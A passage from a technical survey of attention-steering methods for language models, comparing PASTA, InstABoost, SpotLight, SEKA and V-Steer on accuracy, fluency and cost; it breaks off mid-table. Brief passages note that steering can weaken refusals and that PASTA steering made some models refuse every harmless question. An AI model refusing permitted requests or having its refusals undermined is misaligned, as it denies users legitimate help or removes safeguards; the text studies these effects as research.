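| Top k on every task (PASTA) | 95.5 | 85.2 | 91.5 / 18.6 |

The 18.6% result appears only with PASTA's standard choice of heads, a set shared across tasks. Heads picked for the JSON task gave four times as many correct answers, but lowered the share of valid output by about 6 points. Profiling on the target task is therefore the better choice when labelled examples of it are available. The shared set makes sense mainly for tasks without labels, and in GPT-J it was barely shared across tasks.

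### Three explanations for the disagreement

Guardieiro and colleagues ran InstABoost on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which also has 1,024 heads, and steered all of them. It did better on average than their version of PASTA in each of five groups of tasks. The comparison doesn't show whether selecting heads is worthwhile, because they tuned InstABoost's multiplier on validation data but left PASTA's at 100. They also set PASTA's $k$ to 700, so a head qualified if it ranked above the bottom third on every task, and they don't report how many did.

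The experiments behind the dispute differ in at least three ways, and no published test varies them one at a time. The discussion below is therefore inference, except for the measurements it draws on.

The case for steering all heads depends on the bias being small, so that it hardly changes a head that pays little attention to the instruction. InstABoost's multiplier was at most 20, but PASTA's is 100, which makes a head that gave the instruction 1% of its attention give it about half. If that happens in all 1,024 heads, few are left to attend mainly to the biography.

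A weak bias thus acts mostly in heads that already attend to the span. *Post-Hoc Attention Steering of Large Language Models for Robust Code Understanding* (2026) selects such heads deliberately. It measures how much attention each head pays to the relevant parts of a prompt just before the first word of the answer, then steers roughly the top quarter of heads in each steered layer. The stated aim is to shift attention strongly without disturbing unrelated heads.

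Strength could still be the explanation, even though Zhang, Yu and colleagues saw no dramatic change in accuracy when they varied the multiplier from 50 to 3,000. They steered only selected heads, where a multiplier of 50 already has close to the maximum effect. It raises a span from 10% of a head's attention to 85%, and 3,000 raises it to 99.7%. The heads they didn't steer could still attend to the rest of the prompt. When every head is steered, there are no such heads left, so the multiplier should matter much more.

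PASTA's main experiments used base models, while Llama-3-8B-Instruct was trained to follow instructions. This training may make a model more tolerant of extra attention to an instruction. Strong steering of selected heads also helps instruction-tuned models. With PASTA's multiplier of 100, Zhang, Yu and colleagues raised exact matches in Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 42.6% to 58.1% on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several passages. They also found that steering more heads could lower accuracy slightly, though they don't report steering all 1,024. InstABoost steers every head in this same model successfully, so instruction tuning alone doesn't seem to remove the harm from steering too many heads at full strength.

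Results on Vicuna-7B, an instruction-tuned version of LLaMA-7B, also suggest that the choice of heads still matters after instruction tuning. Zhang and colleagues steered Vicuna-7B with heads they had profiled on the base model. The shared set barely changed the rate of valid JSON, from 65.4% to 66.1%, and lowered the rate of correct output from 61.8% to 56.0%. The heads that were best for the JSON task raised these rates to 90.5% and 86.5%.

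Focusing too much on the instruction hurts performance on the JSON task, because the instruction gives the format and the biography gives the answer. It lowers scores less on many of InstABoost's tasks. In six of the fifteen, the model must answer questions as if it felt a certain emotion, and it succeeds if a classifier detects that emotion in the reply. A reply that expresses sadness but ignores the question still counts as a success. Guardieiro and colleagues scored relevance separately for this reason, but their main success scores for these tasks don't include it.

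The position of the span may matter too. In PASTA's JSON task, the instruction comes at the end, far from the attention sink. The head in the earlier example puts 80% of its attention on the sink, 5% on the instruction and 15% elsewhere. A multiplier of 100 on the instruction raises its share to 84% and cuts the sink's to 13%, so a head that contributed almost nothing now passes on much more information about the instruction. If the span includes the sink, as InstABoost's formula implies, a multiplier of 19 would raise the instruction's share in the same head only from 5% to 5.8%, although the share of the rest of the prompt would fall from 15% to 0.9%.

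### The closest direct test

Zeng and colleagues compared steering selected heads with steering all heads in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Their method, V-Steer, changes the value vectors in the KV cache instead of the attention weights, and it selects heads by their contribution to the next token. It multiplies the values of a system instruction by 3.5 and those of a conflicting user instruction by 0.25. In a typical prompt, the system message specifies at least ten sentences and the user asks for fewer than five. The score is how often the model follows the system message, averaged here over four versions of the test. An output counts as collapsed if it contains the same five-token sequence more than twice.

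| Heads edited | Obeys the system message | Collapsed outputs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.9% | Not reported |
| Selected | 82.0% | 0.02% |
| All | 83.0% | 0.29% |
| A random half | 61.6% | 0.35% |
| All except the selected ones | 9.8% | 0.38% |

Editing only selected heads instead of all of them made no real difference to accuracy, because the unselected heads had almost no effect on whether the model followed instructions. Collapse was rare even when all heads were edited, at about 3 outputs in 1,000. Zeng and colleagues emphasise that this is 14 times the rate for selected heads, but that rate was 0.02%, which could come from a single bad output in 5,000. Editing a random half of the heads caused at least as much collapse as editing all of them, so the number of heads edited can't be the only cause.

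This result suggests that steering every head is fairly safe in an instruction-tuned model at moderate strength. It doesn't carry over directly to attention reweighting, because changing the values of some tokens takes no attention away from the others, while reweighting can make a model lose the biography by drawing attention away from it. Zeng and colleagues also tried PASTA's multiplicative rule in their selected heads and in all heads, after tuning its strength. They report that it reached 58% to 79% on the same benchmark, where unsteered models stayed below 18%. They don't give separate figures for selected and all heads, and their version also suppressed the user's conflicting instruction.

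Differences in steering strength most likely explain the disagreement, with the choice of tasks affecting how visible the damage is. A small experiment could test this by steering LLaMA-7B and Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the JSON task and one of the emotion tasks, with multipliers of 5, 20 and 100. Each combination would be run with steering in the profiled heads, in a random set of the same number of heads, and in all heads, always leaving the first token outside the steered span. This would take 36 steered runs after profiling. Each run would need to be scored on both whether the model follows the instruction and whether it uses the rest of the prompt. If strength is the cause, steering all heads should help both models at 5 and harm both at 100. If instruction tuning is the cause, it should harm LLaMA-7B at every strength and Llama-3-8B-Instruct at none. If the tasks are the cause, it should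 harm performance on the JSON task in both models even at 5.

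## Setting the strength without spoiling the text

After choosing a span, a rule and a set of heads, a user still has to set the strength, such as InstABoost's multiplier $M$ or SpotLight's target. The right value depends partly on how many heads the method steers. If the strength is too low, the model doesn't follow the instruction. Too much strength damages the text, which a score can miss if it measures only whether the model follows the instruction.

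### What over-focus and collapse look like

Guardieiro and colleagues asked Llama-3-8B-Instruct "How do you define art?" and steered it to answer sadly. A second model rated each reply from 0 to 2 for fluency and for relevance to the question. The activation-steering vector came from contrasting sad sentences with sentences expressing other emotions.

| Method and strength | Fluency | Relevance | The reply |
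|---|---|---|---|
| Activation steering, 0.4 | 1 | 2 | Calls art "a reflection of the human condition" |
| Activation steering, 0.6 | 0 | 0 | Loops through "a sense of loss that is a sense of grief" |
| SpotLight, target 0.2 | 1 | 2 | Sighs repeatedly, but does define art |
| SpotLight, target 0.4 | 1 | 0 | Declares its sadness and never mentions art |
| InstABoost, M = 3 | 2 | 2 | Sobs, and says art is meant to convey emotions and ideas |
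| InstABoost, M = 19 | 1 | 2 | Calls art a way to express profound feelings |

The second reply has collapsed. Collapse is fairly easy to detect because the text repeats itself, so a program can count repeated five-token sequences, as Zeng and colleagues did.

The fourth reply shows over-focus. It is grammatical and very sad, so it passes a repetition count, a fluency check and a test for sadness. One clue is that it copies the instruction's wording, "respond to the following question as if". The same copying happened when the instruction was to answer as if seeking power and the question was whether to fabricate evidence against a corrupt politician. SpotLight's reply was "I seek to stop the politician as if you were seeking power."

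Over-focus can also produce a coherent response that is wrong for the question. In Venkateswaran and Contractor's refusal tests, two of the seven models refused every harmless question when steered with PASTA, including questions such as how to "blow up on social media". Raising SpotLight's target increased correct refusals but reduced answers to harmless questions.

The formulas suggest why the two kinds of steering tend to fail differently. As $M$ grows, a head's output approaches the average value vector of the steered span. The head still carries information from the instruction but none from the question, which is consistent with a reply that recites the instruction. Adding a vector has no such limit on its effect. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, prove that a large enough vector dominates the hidden state, so the prediction no longer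 depends on the prompt. However, Venkateswaran and Contractor also got incoherent text from SpotLight when they set an extreme target.

### Tuning against a floor on quality

For activation steering, Taimeskhanov and colleagues propose finding the strength at which the output clearly degenerates, then searching below it for the strongest effect that stays within a quality budget. The same approach works for attention reweighting:

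1. Set minimum scores for fluency and relevance before looking at any results.
2. Generate replies to the validation prompts at increasing strengths, for example $M$ = 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16. These are equal steps in the bias $B$, and $M = 1$ is the plain instruction.
3. Score obedience, fluency and relevance separately, and count collapsed replies.
4. Discard every strength that misses either minimum.
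5. Take the most obedient of the rest. If several are about equally obedient, take the weakest.
6. Run the chosen strength on the test set and report all three scores.

The weakest setting is preferable in step 5 because small differences in obedience are often noise. With 50 validation prompts and a success rate near 50%, one standard error is 7 percentage points. When answers can be right or wrong, correctness is a better check than relevance, since a relevant reply can still be wrong. An unrelated benchmark is also useful because some methods, such as value editing, can reduce general ability.

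The minimum matters because incoherent text can score well on obedience. Zeng and colleagues found this in testing whether a model follows its system prompt when the user tries to override it. Their value-editing method scored higher at extreme strengths partly because the replies had become incoherent, and an incoherent reply doesn't carry out the override. They concluded that an average score isn't enough to choose the strength.

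Requiring a minimum average fluency can still let bad replies through. An average of 1 could mean that every reply is slightly awkward, or that half are perfect and half are gibberish. Limiting the share of replies that score 0 would rule out the second case.

An alternative is to combine the scores so that a zero on any of them ruins the total. AxBench, a benchmark for steering methods, does this. As *Steering LLMs?* (2026) explains, a judge model rates each reply from 0 to 2 for fluency $f$, for following the user's request $r$ and for expressing the target concept $c$. The overall score is their harmonic mean:

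$$\frac{3}{1/f + 1/r + 1/c}$$

Suppose each InstABoost and SpotLight reply about art gets 2 for sadness, and its relevance rating is used as $r$. InstABoost then scores 2 at $M = 3$ and 1.5 at $M = 19$. SpotLight scores 0 at a target of 0.4, whereas an ordinary average would give it 1. The formula's drawback is that it fixes the trade-off, so lowering any one rating from 2 to 1 reduces the score by the same amount. A floor is better for someone who can say how much damage is acceptable.

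When prompts are few, cross-validation avoids choosing and scoring a strength on the same examples. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) compared 14 strengths of activation steering on only 16 text openings. It split the openings into five groups, chose the best strength on four groups, scored it on the fifth, and repeated this until each group had been used for scoring once. The chosen strength can differ between rounds, so the resulting score measures the selection procedure rather than any single strength.

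All of this relies on the judge model. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) reports that AxBench's creators compared its judges with five people, who each rated 30 steered texts. The judges agreed with people about as well as people agreed with one another. This is reassuring, but all the texts came from one layer of one model.

### InstABoost on fifteen tasks

Guardieiro and colleagues tested InstABoost on 15 tasks with Llama-3-8B-Instruct:

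- **Emotion (six tasks).** The model answers 50 questions as if feeling anger, disgust, fear, joy, sadness or surprise.
- **Persona (four tasks).** The model answers as if seeking power or wealth, in multiple-choice and open questions.
- **Question answering (two tasks).** One is general knowledge, and the other asks the model to choose between a true answer and a plausible false one.
- **Toxicity (one task).** The model must continue a text politely where it would normally continue it in a toxic way.

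The remaining two tasks show that the same lever can also weaken a model's refusals.

They tuned the methods on validation examples and reported results on separate ones. For InstABoost they tried values of $M$ from 1 to 20, and for SpotLight five targets from 0.1 to 0.3. For activation steering they tried strengths from 0.1 to 1 in layers 13 to 18. They left PASTA's settings fixed. For the other methods, they chose the setting with the highest success rate among those with an average fluency of at least 1, as rated by Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash.

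| Method | Emotion | Persona | Question answering | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.59 | 0.05 |
| Plain instruction | 0.69 | 0.86 | 0.63 | 0.64 |
| Best activation steering | 0.53 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.48 |
| PASTA | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.56 | 0.58 |
| SpotLight | 0.93 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| InstABoost | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.62 |

The activation-steering row gives the best score among five methods in each column, calculated from the scores for individual tasks. The paper's own summary lists identical scores for two of these methods, although their task scores are quite different.

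The plain instruction beats the best activation steering in every column, without access to the model's internals. InstABoost clearly improves on the plain instruction for emotions, mostly in three of the six tasks, where success rose from 0.50 to 0.92 for fear, from 0.60 to 0.94 for sadness and from 0.38 to 0.66 for joy. Disgust and surprise had almost no room for improvement because the plain instruction already succeeded at least 98% of the time.

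SpotLight's higher emotion score comes mainly from anger, where it succeeded every time and InstABoost succeeded 78% of the time. But SpotLight's angry replies averaged 1.16 for fluency, against 2.00 for InstABoost. Over all six emotions, fluency averaged 1.42 for SpotLight, 1.74 for InstABoost and 1.76 for the plain instruction. SpotLight's averages for anger and sadness (1.04) are close to 1, the minimum the rule allows. A search for the highest success rate tends to end near that minimum because fluency above it doesn't affect which setting is chosen.

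The persona gain is smaller but probably real, since InstABoost beat the plain instruction by 6 to 8 percentage points on all four tasks. Question answering didn't improve. The instruction there only asks for a correct answer, and more attention to it can't supply a fact the model doesn't know. The small difference in toxicity is well within the margin of error, and the measure is loose because refusing to continue the text also counts as success.

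Guardieiro and colleagues write that InstABoost never performs worse than the plain instruction. This is true within the margin of error, but InstABoost had an advantage because its search included $M = 1$, which changes nothing. Tuning could therefore switch InstABoost off wherever it didn't help. PASTA had no such option, and even SpotLight's lowest target changes any head that gives the instruction less than 10% of its attention.

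A bigger weakness is that the tuning rule set a minimum for fluency but none for relevance. The fluency judge was instructed to ignore relevance, so the rule could select an over-focused setting. The sad SpotLight reply at a target of 0.4 would have passed, with a fluency of 1 and a relevance of 0. InstABoost's replies can also drift from the question. In one printed sample, which asks for the world's longest river, the plain instruction produces a sad reply that names the Nile. InstABoost's reply is about tears and lost chances, and names no river before the sample breaks off.

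Requiring a minimum fluency score on validation data didn't guarantee readable text in the test. One kind of activation steering averaged only 0.20 for fluency when steering toward surprise, and another averaged 0.26 for anger. With 50 replies, chance can't explain such a drop from 1. The paper doesn't explain it either, but perhaps no setting met the minimum in those cases, or the validation prompts were easier.

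### How quality falls as strength rises

Guardieiro and colleagues also raised the strength step by step on the sadness task and the open questions about power. Fluency dropped sharply with activation steering. SpotLight's text stayed fairly fluent but quickly lost relevance. InstABoost's text gradually lost a little fluency and relevance while its success rate rose. They suggest that adding a vector can push hidden states into combinations that never arose in training, and that reweighting attention is less likely to do so.

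The comparison between SpotLight and InstABoost is less clear than it looks, because their strength settings have different scales. The plots pair values of $M$ from 3 to 19 with SpotLight targets from 0.1 to 0.9, but the paired settings don't change attention equally. In a head that gives the instruction 1% of its attention, $M = 19$ raises the share to 16%, while a target of 0.9 raises it to 48%. Targets above 0.3 were also outside the range that Guardieiro and colleagues searched when tuning SpotLight. A fairer plot would show how much quality each method loses at the same level of obedience. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* takes this approach, plotting the loss on each quality measure against how strongly the text expresses the target concept.

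At low targets, SpotLight seems to do little damage. Venkateswaran and Contractor judged the replies at their usual target of 0.1 with a reward model, which predicts which of two replies people would prefer. It chose the steered reply over the unsteered one in 50% to 60% of cases on most tasks. Results on formatting instructions also changed little as they raised the target, unlike the answers to harmless questions. A safe strength therefore depends on the task, and in particular on how much the reply needs from the rest of the prompt. (In *Enhancing Instruction Following of LLMs via Activation Steering with Dynamic Rejection* (2026), which rebuilt SpotLight, a target of 0.3 clearly hurt results and 0.1 worked better.)

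Steering can reduce fluency and relevance at the same time. In *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025), replies produced with activation steering scored 44.0 for relevance, compared with 78.6 and 82.4 for two ways of prompting, and 49.3 for coherence, compared with about 88 for prompting.

Changing attention can also do harm, even when it leaves the value vectors alone. Luo and colleagues added vectors only to the queries of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. When they steered for two traits, wealth-seeking and corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), the model's average usefulness fell to nearly zero at high strengths. They attribute this to attention moving away from tokens that held necessary context. Their vectors can shift attention between any tokens in the prompt, so boosting a single instruction may have a different effect, but the result shows how much damage misplaced attention can cause.

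### Instructions and context as competing rules

InstABoost's theory of competing rules builds on *Logicbreaks*, in which Xue, Khare and colleagues (2024) studied rules of the form "if P and Q, then R". They proved that small transformers can follow such rules faithfully, but that a carefully written prompt can still mislead them.

In the version by Guardieiro and colleagues, the model has a list of facts at each step that it treats as true or false, and a rule applies if all its conditions are true. As before, $m$ instruction rules and $k$ other rules apply, and the boost multiplies the weight of each instruction rule by $M = e^B$. The other rules include those from the text written so far. Each rule that applies pushes its conclusion toward "true" by an amount proportional to its attention:

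$$\text{instruction rule: } \frac{\mu M}{mM + k}, \qquad \text{other rule: } \frac{\mu}{mM + k}$$

Here $\mu$ is a fixed scale. A new fact counts as true if the total push reaches 2/3 and as false if it is 1/3 or less. The theory has no guarantee for totals in between.

A larger $M$ weakens every other rule, because it increases the denominator they share. Take one instruction rule, four others and $\mu = 5$, so that each rule pushes by exactly 1 before any boost:

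| M | B | Push from the instruction rule | Push from each other rule | A fact that one other rule supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | True |
| 3.5 | 1.25 | 2.33 | 0.67 | Just true |
| 6 | 1.79 | 3.00 | 0.50 | Undecided |
| 11 | 2.40 | 3.67 | 0.33 | False |

At $M = 11$, the model fails to draw a conclusion that the user's text supports, even though nothing in the instruction contradicts it. In the theory's terms, this is over-focus. Up to $M = 3.5$, the model still draws every correct conclusion, so there is a range in which boosting protects the instruction without losing any of them.

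The theory also predicts that the protection weakens in long replies, because every step of generation adds at least one competing rule. With one instruction rule and $M = 5$, overriding it by erasing a fact takes 1.8 times as much influence as before if four other rules apply, but only 1.04 times as much if 99 do.

In PASTA's JSON task, steering sometimes made the model lose the person's occupation. The theory fits this result poorly. It predicts that boosting the instruction, at any strength within the allowed range, does no harm when the user's text contains facts but no rules, and the biography in this task supplies only facts. The idealised model already holds the user's facts in its current state, so it doesn't need attention to recall them. A real model has to fetch the occupation from the biography through attention, and boosting the instruction can prevent that.

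Guardieiro and colleagues also use the theory to explain why SpotLight loses relevance, but their proof has a gap because it assumes that the instruction has at least the target share of attention after the boost. As shown earlier, a boosted span ends up below the target, so the assumption holds only in heads that SpotLight doesn't change. SpotLight can still weaken context, as any large bias can, but the proof doesn't show that it is worse than a constant bias.

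### What the small-model test supports

The proofs assume that every rule that applies has the same attention score, and that every other rule scores lower by at least a fixed gap. The bias $B$ must be smaller than that gap, or it could activate instruction rules that don't apply. The value vector of a rule must contain exactly its conclusion. Real prompts don't meet these assumptions, because scores vary widely from token to token, the attention sink often takes most of the weight, and "sound sad" is not a rule that makes one fact true. Guardieiro and colleagues acknowledge that their theory covers only simple rules.

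They tested it on a small transformer that had learned to solve artificial logic puzzles of the kind Xue and colleagues used. They added misleading rules to the input and counted how many times they had to repeat them before the model forgot a fact or failed to apply a rule. Larger values of $B$ required more repetitions, as the theory predicted. The third type of error, accepting a fact that didn't follow from the rules, was hard to produce reliably, so they instead measured how much less the model's output depended on the rest of the input. Boosting slowed this decline too.

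On puzzles without misleading rules, accuracy fell from 99.6% with no bias to 99.3% at $B = 2.5$, a multiplier of about 12. A fairly strong boost can therefore leave accuracy almost unchanged in a model of this kind. This result barely tests the theory's prediction about over-focus, because a loss of 0.3 points is far from the breakdown expected at some larger bias. The experiments on Llama-3-8B-Instruct allowed multipliers up to 20, or $B = 3.0$, beyond the range of the small-model test.

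The small model also learned a task much like the one the theory describes, so its results are weak evidence about a model trained on ordinary text. The art replies fit the theory, but they would fit any explanation in which the instruction takes attention away from the question. Nobody can count $m$ and $k$ or measure $\mu$ in a real model, so $B$ can't be calculated from the theory and still has to be chosen using validation data.

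## Editing keys or values instead, and what each option costs to run

PASTA and similar methods change attention weights after the softmax. Fast attention code never stores those weights in full, so editing them requires switching to slower code. SEKA and V-Steer, both from 2026, avoid this by editing the vectors that go into the attention computation. SEKA changes the keys, and V-Steer changes the values.

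### Why editing the weights is slow

A head's attention weights form a table with a row and a column for every token in the prompt. For a prompt of 4,362 tokens, the table has 19 million entries. At two bytes per entry, the tables for a layer of 32 heads take up about 1.2 gigabytes, and a batch of ten such prompts takes up about 12 gigabytes.

FlashAttention, the standard fast method, never builds this table. It loads queries, keys and values in small blocks into fast memory on the graphics chip, computes the scores for one block, and uses them to add that block's values to a running weighted sum. It also keeps a running total of the exponentiated scores and divides by it at the end, which gives the same output as an ordinary softmax. The method is fast because it moves less data. Wu, Guo and colleagues (2025) note in *FlashBias* that moving data to and from the chip's main memory limits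 the speed of attention more than arithmetic does.

The drawback is that one piece of code computes the whole attention operation, so a user can't change the attention weights between the softmax and the multiplication by the values. *Flex Attention* (Dong, Feng and colleagues, 2024, a different group from the one behind attention modulation) calls this a "software lottery", because researchers can hardly try an idea that the fast code doesn't support.

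Two studies measured how much attention reweighting slows a model. Zeng and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B took 10.3 milliseconds per generated token without it and 24.7 with it, 2.4 times as long. *Spectral Attention Steering for Prompt Highlighting* reports that on prompts averaging 4,362 tokens, PASTA raised Qwen3-8B's time per prompt from 0.55 to 1.58 seconds. It also raised memory use for a batch of ten from 27.6 to 50.8 gigabytes. The extra 23 gigabytes are about the size of two copies of one layer's attention tables.

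### Which biases fast code accepts

Fast code can apply a logit bias without the full attention table, by adding $B$ to a score while the score's block is in fast memory. PASTA's rule can run the same way, since it is equivalent to a logit bias. Both studies conclude that attention reweighting needs the full table, which was true of the code they ran, and Zeng and colleagues say this is so whether the change comes before or after the softmax.

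FlexAttention, a tool that Dong, Feng and colleagues built for the PyTorch library, makes this fairly easy. The user writes a short function that takes one score, its head and the positions of the two tokens, and returns a new score. For InstABoost, the function would add $B$ whenever the attended token lies in the span. For PASTA, it would also check the head. A compiler then builds the function into the fast code.

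According to PyTorch's *FlexAttention + FlashAttention-4*, a post from March 2026, the latest version runs 1.2 to 3.2 times as fast as the previous one on demanding workloads. Colfax Research, which helped build it, measured 95% of the speed of FlashAttention-3 in the forward pass. If $B$ is written into the function as a constant, it becomes part of the compiled code, so each new value tried during tuning triggers another compilation. The function can read $B$ from memory instead, but this sometimes slows it down.

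It is simpler to use the library's ordinary attention function. PyTorch's *torch.nn.functional.scaled_dot_product_attention* documents an optional table of numbers that the function adds to the scores. The function uses a fast implementation if one supports the inputs. NVIDIA's implementation is one candidate. It accepts an added bias and uses the FlashAttention-2 algorithm, according to NVIDIA's *Attention*. While the model processes the prompt, the table must also contain the minus-infinity entries that hide later tokens, because the function does not accept a separate setting for them alongside the table. The table therefore has 19 million entries in the example above. But if every head gets the same bias, the whole model can share one 38-megabyte copy, and each new token needs only one row during generation.

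Wu and colleagues show how to avoid even this table. They split a bias into a part that depends on the query's position and a part that depends on the key's, and attach the two parts to the queries and keys as extra components. They don't discuss steering, but a constant boost to a span is an especially simple case, with one extra component:

$$q_i' = [\,q_i,\ \sqrt{d_k}\,], \qquad k_j' = \begin{cases}[\,k_j,\ B\,] & \text{inside the span}\\ [\,k_j,\ 0\,] & \text{outside it}\end{cases}$$

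Adding a bias $B$ to the attention logits for a span is a kind of key edit. The edit increases the dot product of a query with each key in the span by $\sqrt{d_k}\,B$, and the usual division by $\sqrt{d_k}$ leaves the old score plus $B$.

SpotLight and split-softmax are harder to implement with fast attention because their bias depends on the span's attention mass, which a function that receives one score at a time can't compute. One solution is to run fast attention once beforehand with a value of 1 for every token in the span and 0 for every other token, which outputs exactly that mass, $\pi$. This doubles the attention computation in each steered layer but still avoids building the table.

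The 2.4-fold slowdown therefore comes more from the slow code than from reweighting itself. Neither study timed a logit bias in fast code, so we don't know how much slower it would be than V-Steer or SEKA.

### Stored prompts and closed models

A service that answers many questions about one document can store the document's KV cache to avoid processing it again, but steering can prevent this reuse. Gu, Yao and colleagues (2024) report in *LLMSteer* that an 8-billion-parameter Llama model took 2.04 seconds to process a 5,000-token document, but 0.039 seconds to process a new question when the document's cache was ready. Reweighting attention while the model processes the document changes the hidden states, and therefore the keys and values of later layers. AutoPASTA picks different sentences to emphasise for each question, so each question needs its own cache.

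Gu and colleagues instead steer the document once for all questions. Their model reads it twice, after two different introductory prompts, and they boost the tokens that received high attention both times. Answers arrived 1.4 to 4.8 times as fast as with AutoPASTA. The answers were also better, but each test had only 100 questions, and Gu and colleagues haven't yet separated the effect of the boost from that of the second reading. A boost to a fixed system prompt is the same for every question, so it doesn't need to be redone for each one.

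All of these methods need access to the model's internals. Public interfaces to closed models accept and return text, so outside users can't apply these methods to those models. The company that runs a closed model could, and so can anyone who runs a model with downloadable weights.

### SEKA: editing the keys

SEKA (Spectral Editing Key Amplification) strengthens certain directions in the keys of the highlighted tokens before the model computes any scores. It finds these directions once per model:

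1. GPT-4o writes 100 examples, each with two unrelated sentences and a question about each. One sentence is "The portfolio manager allocates capital across equities and bonds", and its question asks what the manager allocates.
2. The model reads each sentence alone, after its own question, and after the other sentence's question. The question comes first because a token can attend only to earlier tokens.
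3. In each head, SEKA records the keys of the answer's tokens ("capital" in the example) in all three readings.
4. It multiplies the keys from the sentence alone by those from the reading with the relevant question, and averages over tokens. A singular value decomposition breaks the resulting matrix into directions ranked by strength. SEKA keeps the strongest, up to a chosen share of the total.
5. It does the same for the irrelevant question but keeps the weakest directions.

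With $P^+$ and $P^-$ as the projections onto these two sets of directions, each highlighted token's key becomes

$$k' = k + \tfrac{1}{2}\left(g^+ P^+ k + g^- P^- k\right)$$

where the gains $g^+$ and $g^-$ set the strength. SEKA edits only heads in which the answer's keys differ enough between the relevant and the irrelevant question. These are mostly in the middle and late layers.

In 12 of the 15 tuned combinations of model and task, $g^-$ was zero, so the irrelevant question affected only the choice of heads in those cases. The strongest directions in step 4 also may not have much to do with relevance. A token's keys are probably similar with and without the question, so these may be the directions in which keys are large regardless of the question.

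When $g^-$ is zero, the edit adds $g^+\, q\cdot P^+k \,/\, 2\sqrt{d_k}$ to a token's score. Unlike a constant bias, this amount depends on the query, and when it is negative, the highlighted token loses attention. That may explain why, oddly, the best $g^+$ for changing pronouns in Gemma-3-12B was −0.5, which shrinks the supposedly relevant part of the key by a quarter.

AdaSEKA, the adaptive version, learns four sets of directions from different datasets and mixes them for each prompt. In each head, it takes the query $q$ of the prompt's last token and measures how well it lines up with the five strongest directions $u_{m,1},\dots,u_{m,5}$ of set $m$, weighted by their strengths $\sigma$:

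$$a_m = \frac{\sum_{r} (q\cdot u_{m,r})\,\sigma_{m,r}}{\max_{m'}\left|\sum_{r} (q\cdot u_{m',r})\,\sigma_{m',r}\right|}, \qquad k' = k + g\sum_m a_m P_m k$$

This leaves two settings to tune instead of four. But two of the four sets come from the training data for the changed-facts task and for the biographies used in the other two tasks, so AdaSEKA used material similar to the test data.

The tests were PASTA's tasks without JSON formatting, which current models do almost perfectly. The table includes a control with random directions in the selected heads:

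| Model and task | Unsteered | Asterisks | Random directions | SEKA | AdaSEKA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, changed facts | 39.0 | 56.2 | 96.1 | 99.1 | 99.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, occupations | 76.1 | 80.6 | 87.3 | 88.7 | 88.5 |
| Qwen3-8B, pronouns | 98.0 | 98.1 | 98.1 | 98.6 | 99.7 |
| Gemma3-4B, changed facts | 55.0 | 57.6 | 95.1 | 98.0 | 98.7 |
| Gemma3-4B, occupations | 89.9 | 91.0 | 85.6 | 92.4 | 92.9 |
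| Gemma3-4B, pronouns | 41.3 | 38.9 | 53.6 | 81.5 | 93.8 |

SEKA greatly raises scores on changed facts, where it also usually beat PASTA in the study's own re-run. Random directions give most of that gain in these two models, so amplifying the new fact's keys seems to matter more there than the directions SEKA learned. The learned directions clearly help with pronouns in Gemma3-4B and with changed facts in Gemma3-12B, where random directions reached 63.1 and SEKA 98.9. Plain asterisks did slightly better than SEKA on occupations and pronouns in Qwen3-14B.

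SEKA also changed which parts of a long prompt a model used. When one of 30 passages contains the answer, models usually do worst if that passage is in the middle. Highlighting roughly the middle 20 passages raised accuracy there enough that models did better in the middle than at the ends, and steering fewer heads made accuracy more even across positions. Highlighting all 30 didn't help the middle much, probably because the passages compete for the same attention.

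In the speed test where PASTA added 1.03 seconds per prompt, SEKA added 0.03 seconds and almost no memory. AdaSEKA added 0.27 seconds per prompt and 15.6 gigabytes of memory for a batch of ten.

### V-Steer: why the value matters too

SEKA still works through attention weights, and these are an incomplete measure of influence. What a token adds to a head's output is its attention weight times its value vector. Its direct contribution to the score of a possible next word $y$ is

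$$c_j = \alpha_j \; r_y^\top W_O\, v_j$$

where $W_O$ is the head's output matrix and $r_y$ is the vector that the model uses to score $y$. (This leaves out the normalisation before the final scores.) Suppose the attention sink has a weight of 0.80 but its value adds only 0.05 per unit of attention. It contributes 0.04. An instruction with a weight of 0.05 and a value that adds 2 per unit contributes 0.10, or two and a half times as much with a sixteenth of the attention. A token can also have a high weight and push against the word.

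Zeng and colleagues therefore change the values. Multiplying a span's values by $M$ has the same effect on its contribution as multiplying its attention weights by $M$ without renormalising. If the span has 10% of the attention and $M = 3.5$, reweighting attention raises its share to 28% and cuts the rest from 90% to 72%. Changing the values, as V-Steer does, raises the span's effective weight to 35% and leaves the rest at 90%.

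The effective weights now add up to 1.25, so the head's output is 1.25 times what reweighting would produce. In general, the output is $(M\pi + 1 - \pi)\,o'$, where $o'$ is the reweighted output. Both methods produce the same balance between the instruction and everything else within the head. V-Steer has the advantage of preserving the rest of the prompt's full contribution to the hidden state, but it risks increasing the steered heads' outputs relative to those of the other heads.

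V-Steer works as follows when a system instruction conflicts with a user instruction:

1. The model reads the prompt as usual and stores its keys and values. V-Steer notes the most probable first token of the reply.
2. For each head, it adds up the direct contributions to that token from the system instruction, and separately from the user instruction.
3. It selects the heads in which the user instruction contributes more, by at least a small margin.
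4. In those heads, it multiplies the cached values of the system instruction by 3.5 and those of the user instruction by 0.25.
5. The model generates the reply with the edited cache.

V-Steer replaces head profiling with one reading of the prompt. It still needs attention weights for step 2, but only once, and generation runs on unmodified fast code at 10.4 milliseconds per token, nearly the same speed as without steering. In Llama 3 models, several heads share one set of keys and values, so V-Steer edits the shared values if any head in the group qualifies. As a result, some heads get edited values even though their own contributions didn't qualify them.

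Direct contributions ignore how later layers respond. This seems harmless here, although McGrath and colleagues found it could be a serious omission. When Zeng and colleagues selected heads with gradients, which include later effects, obedience in Llama-3.1-8B stayed within about a point of the original in all four versions of the test. It is more surprising that the first token is enough, since it carries little information about some instructions, such as how long the reply should be.

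### Conflicts between system and user

The controlled test, Control Illusion, is the benchmark of contradictory instructions from the earlier comparison of selected heads with all heads. The table gives the range over its four versions, except in the row for the added sentence, which covers only two results per model:

| Share of replies that obey the system | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-70B |
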